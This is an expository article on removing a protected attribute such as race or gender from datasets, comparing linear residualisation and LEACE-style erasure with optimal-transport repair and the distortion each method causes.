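# Removing a protected attribute from data by optimal transport or linear projection, and the distortion it causes

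## Proxies, independence and distortion

Removing a protected attribute from data means changing a dataset so that its other columns no longer carry information about a characteristic such as race or gender. Banks, employers and courts use statistical models trained on past records to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, and many of them want to keep race and gender out of those decisions or have a legal duty to. Statisticians have developed two main families of methods. Linear removal regresses each feature on the protected attribute and subtracts the prediction. Optimal-transport repair moves every group's data onto one common distribution while changing the records as little as possible. Both methods make the records describe people less accurately, and much of the disagreement is about how much information to remove and how much distortion to accept.

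### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the race column before training does little in a segregated city, because a home address predicts race fairly well. A model with ZIP codes among its inputs can score neighbourhoods differently and so reproduce much of the racial pattern in its training records. The ZIP code is then a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois law has barred employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2025).

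Banning one proxy for a protected attribute leaves the others in place. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the case that gave rise to the American doctrine of disparate impact, the US Supreme Court stopped a company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas in hiring, both of which correlated strongly with race. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) take the case's core message to be that using proxies with the same effect as race is functionally the same as using race.

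Every feature in a dataset can also be a proxy. In *An Algorithm for Removing Sensitive Information*, Johndrow and Lum (2019) studied criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with six features per defendant: sex, age, the number of adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. They tested each feature for independence from race and rejected it for all six, with the largest p-value about 3 in 10 million. Small p-values don't show that a dependence is strong, but the models they then trained without the race column still produced drastically different distributions of predicted re-arrest risk by race.

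### What independence guarantees

Write S for the protected attribute, X for the other features and Y for the outcome that a model has to predict, such as repayment or re-arrest. A model is a function g, and its prediction is Ŷ = g(X). A tilde marks transformed features, X̃. (The letters vary in the literature: Johndrow and Lum write Z for the protected attribute, and Feldman and colleagues write X for it and Y for the features.)

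Demographic parity holds when the predictions have the same distribution in every protected group, so that Ŷ is independent of S. For a yes-or-no decision this means equal acceptance rates. If the features are independent of S, every model trained on them alone satisfies it, by a two-step argument that Johndrow and Lum give:

1. The model computes its prediction from X̃ and nothing else, so Ŷ = g(X̃). Once X̃ is fixed, S makes no further difference to Ŷ.
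2. A function of something independent of S is itself independent of S. For any set A of predictions,

$$P(g(\tilde X)\in A \mid S=s) = P(\tilde X\in g^{-1}(A)\mid S=s) = P(\tilde X\in g^{-1}(A)),$$

and the last expression does not contain s.

The guarantee holds for any g, whether it is a regression, a random forest or a model built to discriminate. Y does not have to change either. Feldman and colleagues deliberately leave the outcomes unaltered so that models can still learn to predict them. Different people can therefore adjust the data and build the model. In the workflow that Johndrow and Lum propose, developers receive only adjusted data and never learn anyone's race, while the agency that runs the risk assessment keeps the transformation and applies it to each new arrestee. The guarantee no longer holds if a developer adds an unadjusted feature. It is also limited by the accuracy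 of the estimate of how X depends on S, which in practice comes from a finite sample.

Johndrow and Lum wanted parity because they distrusted their Y. Police arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of Caucasian users, although public health researchers estimate that the two populations use drugs at roughly the same rate, so re-arrest is a skewed measure of re-offending. The case for parity is weaker where Y is trustworthy, and critics object that parity also erases group differences that have a legitimate explanation. Parity also does not measure accuracy within each group, so a model can satisfy it by accepting both groups at the same rate while choosing well in one and almost at random in the other.

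### Covariance, pairwise independence and joint independence

Full independence is a demanding condition, and much of the literature settles for less.

The weakest requirement in common use is zero covariance, Cov(X̃ⱼ, S) = 0 for every feature j. It removes all *linear* association, so a linear regression of S on the features finds nothing. Other kinds of association can survive intact. Let S be a number distributed symmetrically about zero, say a person's age measured from the average in a population where the old and the young mirror each other, and let X = S². Then

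$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,S) = E[S^3] - E[S^2]\,E[S] = 0,$$

because the odd moments of a symmetric distribution vanish. Yet S determines X completely, and X reveals exactly how far a person is from the average age. A model that accepts only people with a small X turns away the youngest and the oldest applicants, and a covariance check raises no alarm.

When S has only two values, zero covariance amounts to equal group means, since Cov(X, S) = π₀π₁(E[X | S=1] − E[X | S=0]), where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Equal means leave room for unequal spreads. Suppose test scores are normal with mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. An employer who hires everyone scoring above 2 takes 2.3% of group 0 and 15.9% of group 1. (There is a benign special case. If the features are normal within each group, with the same covariance matrix, equal means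 make the two distributions identical and zero covariance suffices.)

Pairwise independence closes this gap for each feature separately, by requiring each X̃ⱼ to have the same distribution in every group, but the features' joint distribution can still depend on S. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip independent of S, and let X₂ equal X₁ when S = 0 and the opposite of X₁ when S = 1. In both groups, X₁ and X₂ are each fair coin flips, so an observer who sees only one of them learns nothing about S. An observer who sees both can determine S, because the two differ exactly when S = 1. A model that accepts people whose features differ would therefore accept everyone in group S = 1 and reject everyone else.

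Only joint independence, where the whole vector X̃ is independent of S, supports the two-step argument above. Joint independence implies pairwise independence, which in turn implies zero covariance, but neither converse holds.

The coin example is extreme, but Johndrow and Lum found the same failure in a milder simulation. They drew 10,000 cases with a two-valued protected attribute, one continuous feature and one binary feature, then fitted Y by least squares on each version of the features, leaving out the protected attribute. On the raw features, the predictions differed clearly between the groups. Adjusting each feature separately narrowed the difference, but one group kept a much larger cluster of high predictions. After a joint adjustment (they call joint independence "mutual"), the two distributions were nearly indistinguishable. Even a linear fit showed the pairwise method's failure,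 because the distribution of a weighted sum depends on how its terms vary together as well as on each term alone.

In earlier work, Feldman and colleagues repair multiple features individually, so they get the guarantee only when there is a single feature. An advantage of pairwise adjustment is that each new column keeps a plain meaning, such as a race-adjusted count of prior arrests. A jointly adjusted column is harder to describe because its value also depends on the other columns.

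### Measuring the dependence that remains

Real data rarely reach exact independence, so researchers need a scale for what is left. The disparate impact ratio measures it in the decisions of one classifier g:

$$DI(g) = \frac{P(g(X)=1\mid S=0)}{P(g(X)=1\mid S=1)},$$

where 1 is the favourable decision and S = 0 marks the group that receives it less often. This is the form that del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, use. A ratio of 1 is demographic parity. An employer who hires 30% of women and 50% of men has a ratio of 0.6, and the employer with the cut-off at 2 has a ratio of 0.14, despite the zero covariance.

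The usual threshold is 0.8, which serves only as a benchmark when comparing repair methods. It comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in which the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The rule's legal standing has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII's own disparate-impact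 provisions remain in force for private plaintiffs and state agencies, as the National Law Review points out.

The ratio describes one classifier, whereas somebody who publishes a repaired dataset wants to know about every classifier that anyone might train on it. The way to find out is to try to guess S from the features. For a guessing rule h, the balanced error rate is the average of its error rates in the two groups:

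$$BER(h) = \tfrac12\big[P(h(X)=0\mid S=1) + P(h(X)=1\mid S=0)\big].$$

The balanced error rate is 0 for perfect guessing and ½ for coin-flipping. Averaging the two groups' error rates matters when one group is small. If 90% of people belong to group 1, always guessing 1 is right 90% of the time, but its balanced error rate is still ½.

How low the rate can go depends on the total variation distance between the group distributions μ₀ and μ₁, which is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one set of feature values, d_TV = sup_A |μ₁(A) − μ₀(A)|. If A is the set on which h guesses 1, then BER(h) = ½[1 − (μ₁(A) − μ₀(A))]. The best rule makes the difference in the inner bracket as large as possible, which gives the identity that del Barrio and colleagues prove:

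$$\min_h BER(h) = \tfrac12\,(1 - d_{TV}(\mu_0,\mu_1)).$$

A toy example from Johndrow and Lum has two equal groups and one feature. The feature is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 4 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. The best rule assigns values above 4.5 to group 1 and is wrong 31% of the time in each group, and d_TV is 0.38.

The identity covers all classifiers because any accept-or-reject rule can also serve as a guess at S. If g accepts a share a of group 0 and a share b of group 1, then b − a cannot exceed d_TV. If a/b is 0.8 or less, then b − a is at least a/4, and g has a balanced error rate of at most ½ − a/8 as a guess at S. Feldman and colleagues use this bound to certify data. If even the best guess at S has a balanced error rate above ½ − a/8, no classifier with acceptance rate a in group 0 can breach the four-fifths rule.

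The certificate is much harder to obtain for selective decisions. With a = 0.4, the best guess of S must have an error above 0.45. With a = 0.02, the error must be above 0.4975, so an employer who takes one applicant in fifty can breach the rule even when S is barely guessable from the data. An auditor also cannot search over all guessing rules, and the error of any rule they train is only an upper bound on the minimum. For example, a linear regression of S on the two coin flips has zero coefficients and guesses at chance level, although the two flips together determine S exactly.

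### Distortion

Independence alone is trivial to achieve. Replace everyone's features with the same constant and no model can discriminate, or predict anything. What rules this out is a limit on distortion, by default the mean squared displacement between old and new features:

$$D = E\,\lVert X - \tilde X\rVert^2.$$

In the example with group means 4 and 5, adding 0.5 to every value in group 0 and subtracting 0.5 from every value in group 1 makes the groups identical, with a distortion of 0.25. Setting everyone to the overall mean of 4.5 gives a distortion of 1.25. Giving each person a fresh random draw from the pooled data gives 2.5, even though the overall histogram would look unchanged. This is because distortion measures how far each person's values move, which a comparison of overall distributions does not. Distortion also depends on units (income in cents would far outweigh age in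 years), so features usually need a common scale first.

Some results in the literature use other yardsticks:

- Dependence between the old and the new feature. For the half-point shift, Johndrow and Lum report a correlation of 0.89.
- Preserved rank. Feldman and colleagues require that a person keep the same percentile within their own group. Order across groups can still change: after the shift, a 5.5 from group 0 becomes 6 and overtakes a 6 from group 1, which becomes 5.5.
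- Lost accuracy in predicting Y. Here less is not always better, since, as Feldman and colleagues note, some of the original accuracy may have come from reproducing past discrimination.

Measures of distortion can disagree. Multiplying a feature by ten moves its values far from the originals but doesn't change its correlation with the original feature, anyone's rank or the attainable accuracy.

Linear removal and optimal-transport repair can both be stated as minimising the distortion D subject to a chosen level of removal. A stricter level cannot lower the minimum distortion, because any X̃ that satisfies it also satisfies the weaker levels. Whether it raises the minimum depends on the data. The table gives the minimum distortion for three of the examples above, with two groups of equal size.

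| Data | Zero covariance | Pairwise independence | Joint independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal feature, means 4 and 5, equal spreads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One normal feature, equal means, standard deviations 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two coin flips that differ exactly when S = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second row, independence requires stretching one group and compressing the other until both have a standard deviation of 1.5. In the third row, the joint repair with the least distortion keeps the first coin and sets the second to ½ for everybody. A zero means that the data already meet the weaker condition, so a method that enforces only that condition changes nothing and leaves S as easy to guess as before.

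## The case for linear removal

People who favour linear removal mostly want a method simple enough to check. It has a closed formula, so there is no search to tune. It runs in a fraction of a second on tens of thousands of records, its output columns keep their original units, and no method that reaches zero covariance can move the data less. In *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019) argue that fairness methods typically are hard to interpret, lose accuracy quickly or work with only one kind of model. They instead remove the linear correlations from the data once and then train any model on the result.

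### Residualisation step by step

Residualisation treats each feature separately. For a protected attribute coded as a number, it takes four steps:

1. Centre S by subtracting its mean.
2. Regress the feature Xⱼ on the centred S by least squares. The slope is Cov(Xⱼ, S)/Var(S).
3. Subtract the regression's prediction from Xⱼ and keep the residual.
4. Add back the overall mean of Xⱼ, because the residuals of a regression with an intercept average zero.

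When S is 0 or 1, the slope is the difference between the two group means, and the procedure shifts each group so that its mean equals the overall mean. With groups of equal size and means of 4 and 5, each group shifts by half a point, as in the earlier example.

With several protected attributes, S becomes a vector with one entry per attribute, and the formula is

$$\tilde X = X - \Sigma_{XS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{+}\,(S - E[S]).$$

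Here Σ_XS is the matrix of covariances between the features and the protected attributes, and Σ_SS is the covariance matrix of the protected attributes. The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse unless one protected column is a linear combination of the others. A characteristic with k categories is encoded as k − 1 zero-one columns, and a feature has zero covariance with all of them exactly when its mean is the same in all k groups.

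The regression has to use all the protected columns at once. If an analyst removes race first and gender second, and the two are correlated in the data, subtracting a multiple of gender in the second pass restores some covariance with race.

Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit, includes this procedure as a class named CorrelationRemover. In its documentation S is the matrix of protected columns, with one row per person, and Z is the matrix of the other features, with columns zⱼ. The class computes

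$$w_j^* = \arg\min_w \lVert z_j - (S - \mathbf 1\bar s^{\top})\,w\rVert_2^2, \qquad Z^* = Z - (S - \mathbf 1\bar s^{\top})\,W^*,$$

where s̄ holds the means of the protected columns, **1** is a column of ones and W* collects the weights wⱼ*. Step 4 takes care of itself here. The class centres S but not the features, so what it subtracts averages zero and every feature keeps its mean. It then drops the protected columns. (A parameter α lets the user remove only part of the correlation.)

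Fairlearn's user guide, *Preprocessing*, applies CorrelationRemover to hospital records of diabetes patients. Afterwards, the column marking African American patients has zero correlation with three other columns, such as time in hospital. Those correlations were already low, so the example shows little more than that the code works. The developers expect the method to suit linear and generalised linear models best because it removes only correlation.

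He and colleagues reach the same residuals by geometry. They treat each centred column of n values as an arrow in n-dimensional space, where the correlation between two columns is the cosine of the angle between them. A fair version of the column xⱼ has to stand at right angles to every protected column. Among the columns that do, the one most correlated with xⱼ is its projection,

$$r_j = x_j - \sum_i \bar p_i\,\bar p_i^{\top} x_j,$$

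where the p̄ᵢ are the protected columns after the Gram-Schmidt process has made them perpendicular to each other and of length one. On Adult, a benchmark dataset for predicting income with about 45,000 people, 103 unprotected features and one protected feature, the computation took under 200 milliseconds.

They also argue that residualisation scales better than Johndrow and Lum's method, which estimates each group's whole distribution. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so the amount of data their method needs grows exponentially, while residualisation needs only one more column. But this is partly because residualisation removes only the feature's covariance with each protected column. Suppose a feature is 1 for Black women and white men and 0 for Black men and white women, and the four groups are equally large. Its covariance with both race and gender is zero,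 so residualisation changes nothing. An analyst can fix this by adding the product of race and gender as a third protected column, but if every combination of attributes is covered, the number of columns roughly doubles with each new attribute.

How close do the new features stay to the old ones? He and colleagues report average correlations of 0.993 on German credit data, 0.994 on COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and 0.994 on Adult. I​t helps to know where such numbers come from. If S explains a share R² of a feature's variance, then

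$$\mathrm{Corr}(X_j,\tilde X_j) = \sqrt{1-R^2}, \qquad E(X_j-\tilde X_j)^2 = R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j).$$

A correlation of 0.993 corresponds to an R² of about 1.4%. The features barely changed because, on average, the protected attribute explained very little of them. With group means of 4 and 5, R² is 20%, which gives the earlier correlation of 0.89. A few strong proxies can also change a lot without much effect on an average over a hundred columns.

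The claim that the features stay readable is better supported. A residualised income is still in dollars, and it depends only on the person's income and protected attributes. Some values are odd, though. For example, a defendant with no prior arrests, from a group that averages 4 in a population that averages 3, ends up with −1 prior arrests.

### The coefficients of a model that includes S

Regression theory supplies another argument, the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which the economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published in 1933 and Michael Lovell generalised in 1963. Fit two least-squares regressions, one on the raw features together with S and one on the residualised features alone:

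$$\hat Y = \beta_0 + X\beta + S\gamma, \qquad \hat Y' = \beta_0' + \tilde X\beta'.$$

The theorem is that β′ = β. He et al. prove it by row reduction, but there is a shorter argument. Each raw feature is its residualised version plus a multiple of S, so the first regression can use X̃ and S as its inputs instead, with the same β on X̃ and a different coefficient on S. Since X̃ and S are uncorrelated, dropping S from this regression leaves β unchanged.

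Residualising a feature has a different effect from deleting the protected column. If salaries follow Y = X + S plus noise, where X is the feature with group means 4 and 5, a regression on both X and S gives a coefficient of 1 for each. If the analyst deletes S and refits, the coefficient on X rises to 1.2, because X now picks up part of the effect of S. Regressing on the residualised feature instead gives a coefficient of 1 again. The gap between the groups' average predictions is 2 with S in the model, 1.2 after deletion and 0 after residualisation. A coefficient on a residualised feature therefore measures differences between people in the same group, which is usually what an analyst wants it to measure.

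The equality is exact only for least squares with full removal. For logistic regression, He and colleagues have no proof, though they find similar coefficients numerically. Even for least squares, the groups' predictions match only in their means.

Their experiments show how much this matters for other models. In simulated data with two groups, a logistic classifier trained on the raw features produced one predicted class that was 76.2% "blue" (their label for one group) and another that was 36.5% blue. Residualisation closed most of this gap, changing the shares to 62.7% and 52.9%, but accuracy fell from 0.870 to 0.811. On the Adult dataset, with age as the protected attribute, they trained further models to guess age group from the predictions. Always guessing the larger group would be right 67% of the time. The further models did no better than this using predictions from logistic regression,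 boosted trees or a neural network, but they reached 72% with a random forest's predictions and 73% with a support vector machine's. As He and colleagues note, this test is insensitive when the groups are unequal in size, so the 67% scores are weak evidence that the information is gone. The two higher scores are better evidence that some of it remained.

### The smallest change that gives zero covariance

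No other transformation with zero covariance distorts the data less than residualisation, and the proof is short. Take one feature Xⱼ, any replacement X̃ⱼ that has zero covariance with S, and let Δ = Xⱼ − X̃ⱼ be the movement. Because the replacement has no covariance with S, the movement has to account for all of it, so Cov(Δ, S) = Cov(Xⱼ, S). Regressing Δ on S therefore gives the same slopes b as regressing Xⱼ on S, and

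$$\Delta = E[\Delta] + b^{\top}(S-E[S]) + u, \qquad E[\Delta^2] = E[\Delta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b^{\top}S) + \mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where u has mean zero and no covariance with S. The middle term is the same for every candidate. The other two vanish only if the feature keeps its mean and Δ is exactly the regression's prediction, which is residualisation.

When S has two values, the minimum, summed over the features, is π₀π₁‖δ‖², where δ is the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. For groups of equal size with means of 4 and 5, this is 0.25, as before.

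The proof holds however X̃ⱼ is constructed, even if the replacement is nonlinear, mixes in other columns or adds random noise. The bound therefore also covers every method that aims for full independence, including optimal-transport repair. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version, in which the residual is the nearest replacement under every weighting of the features. The best transformation is therefore the same whatever units the features are measured in, although the amount of distortion changes with the units.

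### Erasing an attribute that nobody recorded

Residualisation is limited in practice because it needs the protected attribute of every person it is applied to, which is often unavailable. For example, a language model turns texts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, but new texts don't come labelled with their authors' gender. Linear erasure avoids this problem by learning one affine map r(x) = Px + b from labelled data and applying it to everyone.

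The covariance of the mapped features with S is PΣ_XS, so the map erases S linearly exactly when PΣ_XS = 0. For a two-valued attribute, this means that P sends δ, the difference between the group means, to zero.

Belrose and colleagues prove that, for a categorical attribute, zero covariance is equivalent to a guarantee about guessing: no linear predictor of S can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, a class that includes squared error and the log loss of logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if every record sat at its group's mean. If the means coincide, all the records sit at one point and a constant guess does as well as anything. (The guarantee is about loss, and a linear score with a well-chosen cut-off can still beat chance, as in the earlier case of equal means and unequal spreads.)

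Belrose and colleagues stop at linear predictors because they conjecture that no tractable method can protect an embedding against every nonlinear predictor without destroying it, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the embedding could contain S in encrypted form. They also point to earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure with kernel methods, where an erasure fitted to one kernel did not generalise well to others. The argument is reasonable for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, but much weaker for a table with six columns per defendant, because an analyst can estimate the distributions directly.

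*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) traces linear erasure to work on word embeddings by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 used principal component analysis to find a gender subspace and projected it out. Later work showed that this left some of the bias behind. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects the data to remove the classifier's direction, and repeats. Ravfogel and colleagues' own method, R-LACE, sets up a game in which one player picks a projection and the other picks the linear classifier that best predicts the attribute from the projected data.

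These methods use orthogonal projections because an orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But the condition PΣ_XS = 0 fixes only which directions must vanish, not which subspace the data land in, and a better choice of subspace can reduce the movement. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, X₁ and S are independent fair coin flips with values −1 and 1, and X₂ = X₁ + S. Only X₂ covaries with S. The best orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead sets X₂ equal to X₁, since X₁ predicts part of X₂ and is independent of S. INLP with a least-squares classifier does worst. Its first round removes the direction X₂ − X₁ and leaves X₁ + S/2 in both columns, which still covaries with S, so a second round removes everything.

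| Method | New values of (X₁, X₂) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Best orthogonal projection | (X₁, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (X₁, X₁) | 1 |

The general formula for LEACE is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XS}}\,W\,(x - E[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+},$$

and it has three stages:

1. *Whiten.* Subtract the mean and multiply by W, which makes the features uncorrelated with one another and gives each a variance of one.
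2. *Project.* Use the orthogonal projection P_{WΣ_XS} to pick out the part of the whitened record that lies along the directions covarying with S.
3. *Unwhiten.* Convert that part back to the original scale with W⁺ and subtract it from x.

The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space, where distances are adjusted for how the features vary together. Undoing the whitening stretches the space, so the projection is generally oblique in the original coordinates. Belrose and colleagues prove that this map has the least distortion of any affine erasure under every weighting of the features.

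When S is 0 or 1 the formula simplifies in a way that makes the comparison with residualisation clear. Let Ŝ(x) be the prediction of S from a linear regression on the features, and let R² now be the share of the variance of S that this regression explains. Then

$$\text{residualisation: } x - \delta\,(S-\pi_1), \qquad \text{LEACE: } x - \delta\,\frac{\hat S(x)-\pi_1}{R^2}.$$

LEACE replaces the true attribute with a prediction from the features, scaled up because predictions are shrunk toward the mean. Its distortion is 1/R² times that of residualisation, where R² is the share of the variance of S that the features explain. If they explain a fifth, the mean squared distance the data moves is five times as large. With a single feature and means of 4 and 5, R² is 0.2 and the distortion is 1.25. LEACE sets everyone to 4.5 in this case, since a single feature has only one direction to remove.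 Not knowing S therefore increases distortion by a large factor when S is hard to predict, but only slightly when the features nearly determine it, as they tend to in large embeddings.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. INLP did not achieve this with a small edit, and R-LACE came close but took roughly a hundred times as long. A profession classifier trained on the original embeddings was 79.3% accurate on those embeddings and 77.3% accurate on the erased ones. The typical gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, when they refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE makes the mean embedding the same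 for women and men overall, but the means can still differ among nurses or among surgeons, and a refitted classifier can exploit that difference.

The choice of projection matters in larger models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so the angle of the projection may not explain the whole difference. Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors. In early experiments, this made the activations of some models grow uncontrollably, and blending in some of the orthogonal projection fixed the problem. The blend still erases S, because a weighted average of two erasing maps also satisfies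 PΣ_XS = 0.

### When erasure leaves nothing, and when it becomes steering

LEACE removes as many dimensions as the rank of Σ_XS, which is one for a two-valued attribute and at most k − 1 for k groups. The loss is tiny in an embedding with 768 dimensions but can be large in a small table. For example, if a table has two features and three racial groups whose means do not lie on one line, the rank is two and LEACE moves every record to the overall mean.

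Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, give an example in which linear removal erases all the data. They ask what a medical model learns from raw data that the doctors' own summary of it does not contain, so S is the summary. In their example, the raw record has four independent normal factors. The summary contains an exact copy of one factor, a noisy copy of another with correlation 0.7, and noisy copies of the remaining two with correlation 0.3. Σ_XS is then a 4 × 4 matrix of full rank, so PΣ_XS = 0 forces P = 0, and LEACE maps every record to zero. LEACE completely removes even the factors with correlation 0.3, and would do so at any correlation above zero.

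Residualisation does far less damage to the same data because it uses the summary itself, including its noise. It removes the exactly shared factor but leaves 51% of the variance of the second factor and 91% of the variance of each of the last two recoverable. Tello Ayala and colleagues propose removing only directions whose correlation with the summary exceeds a threshold. They accept that full erasure is appropriate for fairness and privacy, where even weak proxies matter, so the example mostly counts against LEACE when S has many columns relative to X.

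Another line of work applies the same mathematics to steering generative models, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs to strengthen or suppress a concept in its output. The usual steering vector is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. To suppress the concept, engineers subtract the part of each activation that lies along this vector. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this subtraction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have mean zero, unit variances and no correlations. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions, and when they don't, the subtraction is not the smallest edit that removes the concept.

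Gaintseva and colleagues also extend the formula from erasing a concept to switching it. Their LEACE-Switch requires the covariance with S to change sign instead of vanishing, and the solution is LEACE with twice the subtraction:

$$r(x) = x - 2\,W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XS}}\,W\,(x - E[X]).$$

With two equal groups, this switch exchanges their means. It assumes that every example either has the concept or lacks it, and that the switch should run both ways. MidSteer, a more general method, drops both assumptions, so it can turn one concept into another without doing the reverse. In reported experiments, it switches concepts more reliably than ordinary steering in both language models and image generators. Because the maps are affine, engineers can merge them into the model's existing weights, so the edited model runs as fast as before.

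### When zero covariance is enough

For some data zero covariance already amounts to full independence, and there the case for linear removal is at its strongest. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, came to the question from another direction. They wanted to measure how much a feature matters for an outcome, and to do so they first strip its influence from all the other features. Writing S for the feature to remove, they call a transformation optimal if it meets three conditions:

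- X̃ is a deterministic function of the original data, S included.
- X̃ is independent of S.
- X̃ and S together carry as much information about Y as the original data did.

They prove that regression residuals are optimal when all the features, including S, are jointly Gaussian. Only the second condition needs the Gaussian assumption. Residuals are linear combinations of jointly Gaussian variables, so they are jointly Gaussian with S, and for such variables zero covariance implies independence. The third condition holds for any data, since anyone who has both X̃ and S can add the subtracted part back and recover X. (Janssen and colleagues also tried the linear method on breast-cancer gene data, where it picked out the relevant genes more accurately than a version based on optimal transport.)

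Their definition of optimal does not include distortion, but the earlier bound shows that residualisation moves the data as little as zero covariance allows. For jointly Gaussian data, residualisation also gives joint independence, so no method, linear or nonlinear, can reach independence with less movement.

The theorem does not cover race or gender, because every component of a jointly Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, and a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 is not. A two-valued S therefore cannot be jointly Gaussian with X, even if X is Gaussian. Residualisation moves each group as a block without reshaping it, so it makes the groups identical exactly when they originally differ only by a shift. Under such a shift, the distribution of X has the same shape, spread and internal correlations in every group, and only its position changes. The shared shape can be anything. LEACE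 also achieves joint independence under a pure shift, because it sends all the group means to one point and treats the deviations from them alike.

How often real features satisfy this condition is an empirical question, but a change of scale sometimes helps. If one group's incomes are 20% higher at every level, the groups differ in spread as well as position. Their log incomes differ only by a shift, so an analyst can residualise those instead.

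Residualisation can make S easier to predict from a yes-or-no feature, and changing the feature's scale doesn't prevent this. Suppose 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 own a home, and the groups are equally large. Residualisation adds 0.1 to everyone in group 0 and subtracts 0.1 from everyone in group 1. The values 0 and 1 become 0.1 and 1.1 in group 0, and −0.1 and 0.9 in group 1. The group means are now equal, so a linear regression can't use the feature to predict S. But each value occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can predict S without error. Before the transformation, the best guess from this feature had a balanced error rate of 0.4. LEACE can't reveal more about S than X already did, because its output is a function of X alone.

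## The case for full independence by optimal transport

Linear removal equalises only the groups' means, so a model can still use any other difference between the groups, as the decision tree does with home ownership. Only equal distributions guarantee demographic parity for every model. If the distributions differ at all, some set A of feature values is more common in one group than in the other, and a model that accepts exactly the people whose features are in A violates demographic parity.

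Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least effort, a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. The squared Wasserstein distance measures that effort:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\min E\lVert X-\tilde X\rVert^2.$$

The minimum is over all couplings, which are the ways of pairing old values X, distributed as μ, with new values X̃, distributed as ν. A coupling can send everyone with the same old value to one new value or spread them over several.

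The case for transport is that it reaches equal distributions with the least possible distortion. Suppose X̃ is independent of S and has distribution ν. Then every group s has moved from its own distribution μₛ to ν, which takes at least W₂²(μₛ, ν) on average, so

$$D=\sum_s \pi_s\,E\big[\lVert X-\tilde X\rVert^2\mid S=s\big]\;\ge\;\sum_s \pi_s W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)\;\ge\;\sum_s \pi_s W_2^2(\mu_s,\mu_B).$$

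The barycenter μ_B is by definition the ν that minimizes the middle sum. Moving each group to the barycenter by its optimal coupling turns both inequalities into equalities. So no other method of achieving full independence, random or deterministic, distorts the data less.

With two groups, the minimum distortion is π₀π₁W₂²(μ₀, μ₁). The optimal coupling pairs each person with a counterpart in the other group. People in group 0 move a fraction π₁ of the way to their counterparts, and people in group 1 move a fraction π₀ of the way to theirs, so each pair ends at the same point. For two groups of equal size whose distributions differ only in their means, 4 and 5, the minimum is 0.25.

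### The quantile map for one feature

For a single continuous feature, the cheapest coupling has a simple formula with two steps:

1. Find the person's quantile within their own group, u = Fₛ(x), which is the share of the group with a value of x or less.
2. Read off the value at the same quantile of the target distribution G, so x̃ = G⁻¹(u).

Johndrow and Lum work through an example with two groups, whose means are 4 and 5, and a normal target distribution with mean 4.5. All three have a standard deviation of 1. In the group with mean 5, a person with x = 6 is one standard deviation above the mean, at quantile 0.84. The 0.84 quantile of the target is 5.5, so 6 becomes 5.5. In the other group, a person with x = 5 is also at quantile 0.84, so 5 also becomes 5.5.

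Residualisation gives the same values here because the groups differ only by a shift. The two methods give different values when the spreads differ, as in an invented example from Feldman and colleagues. Women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. Optimal transport moves both groups to a target distribution with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 625. With equally large groups, residualisation would give the man 575 and the woman 675, and a high cut-off would still accept more women than men because women's scores would remain more spread out.

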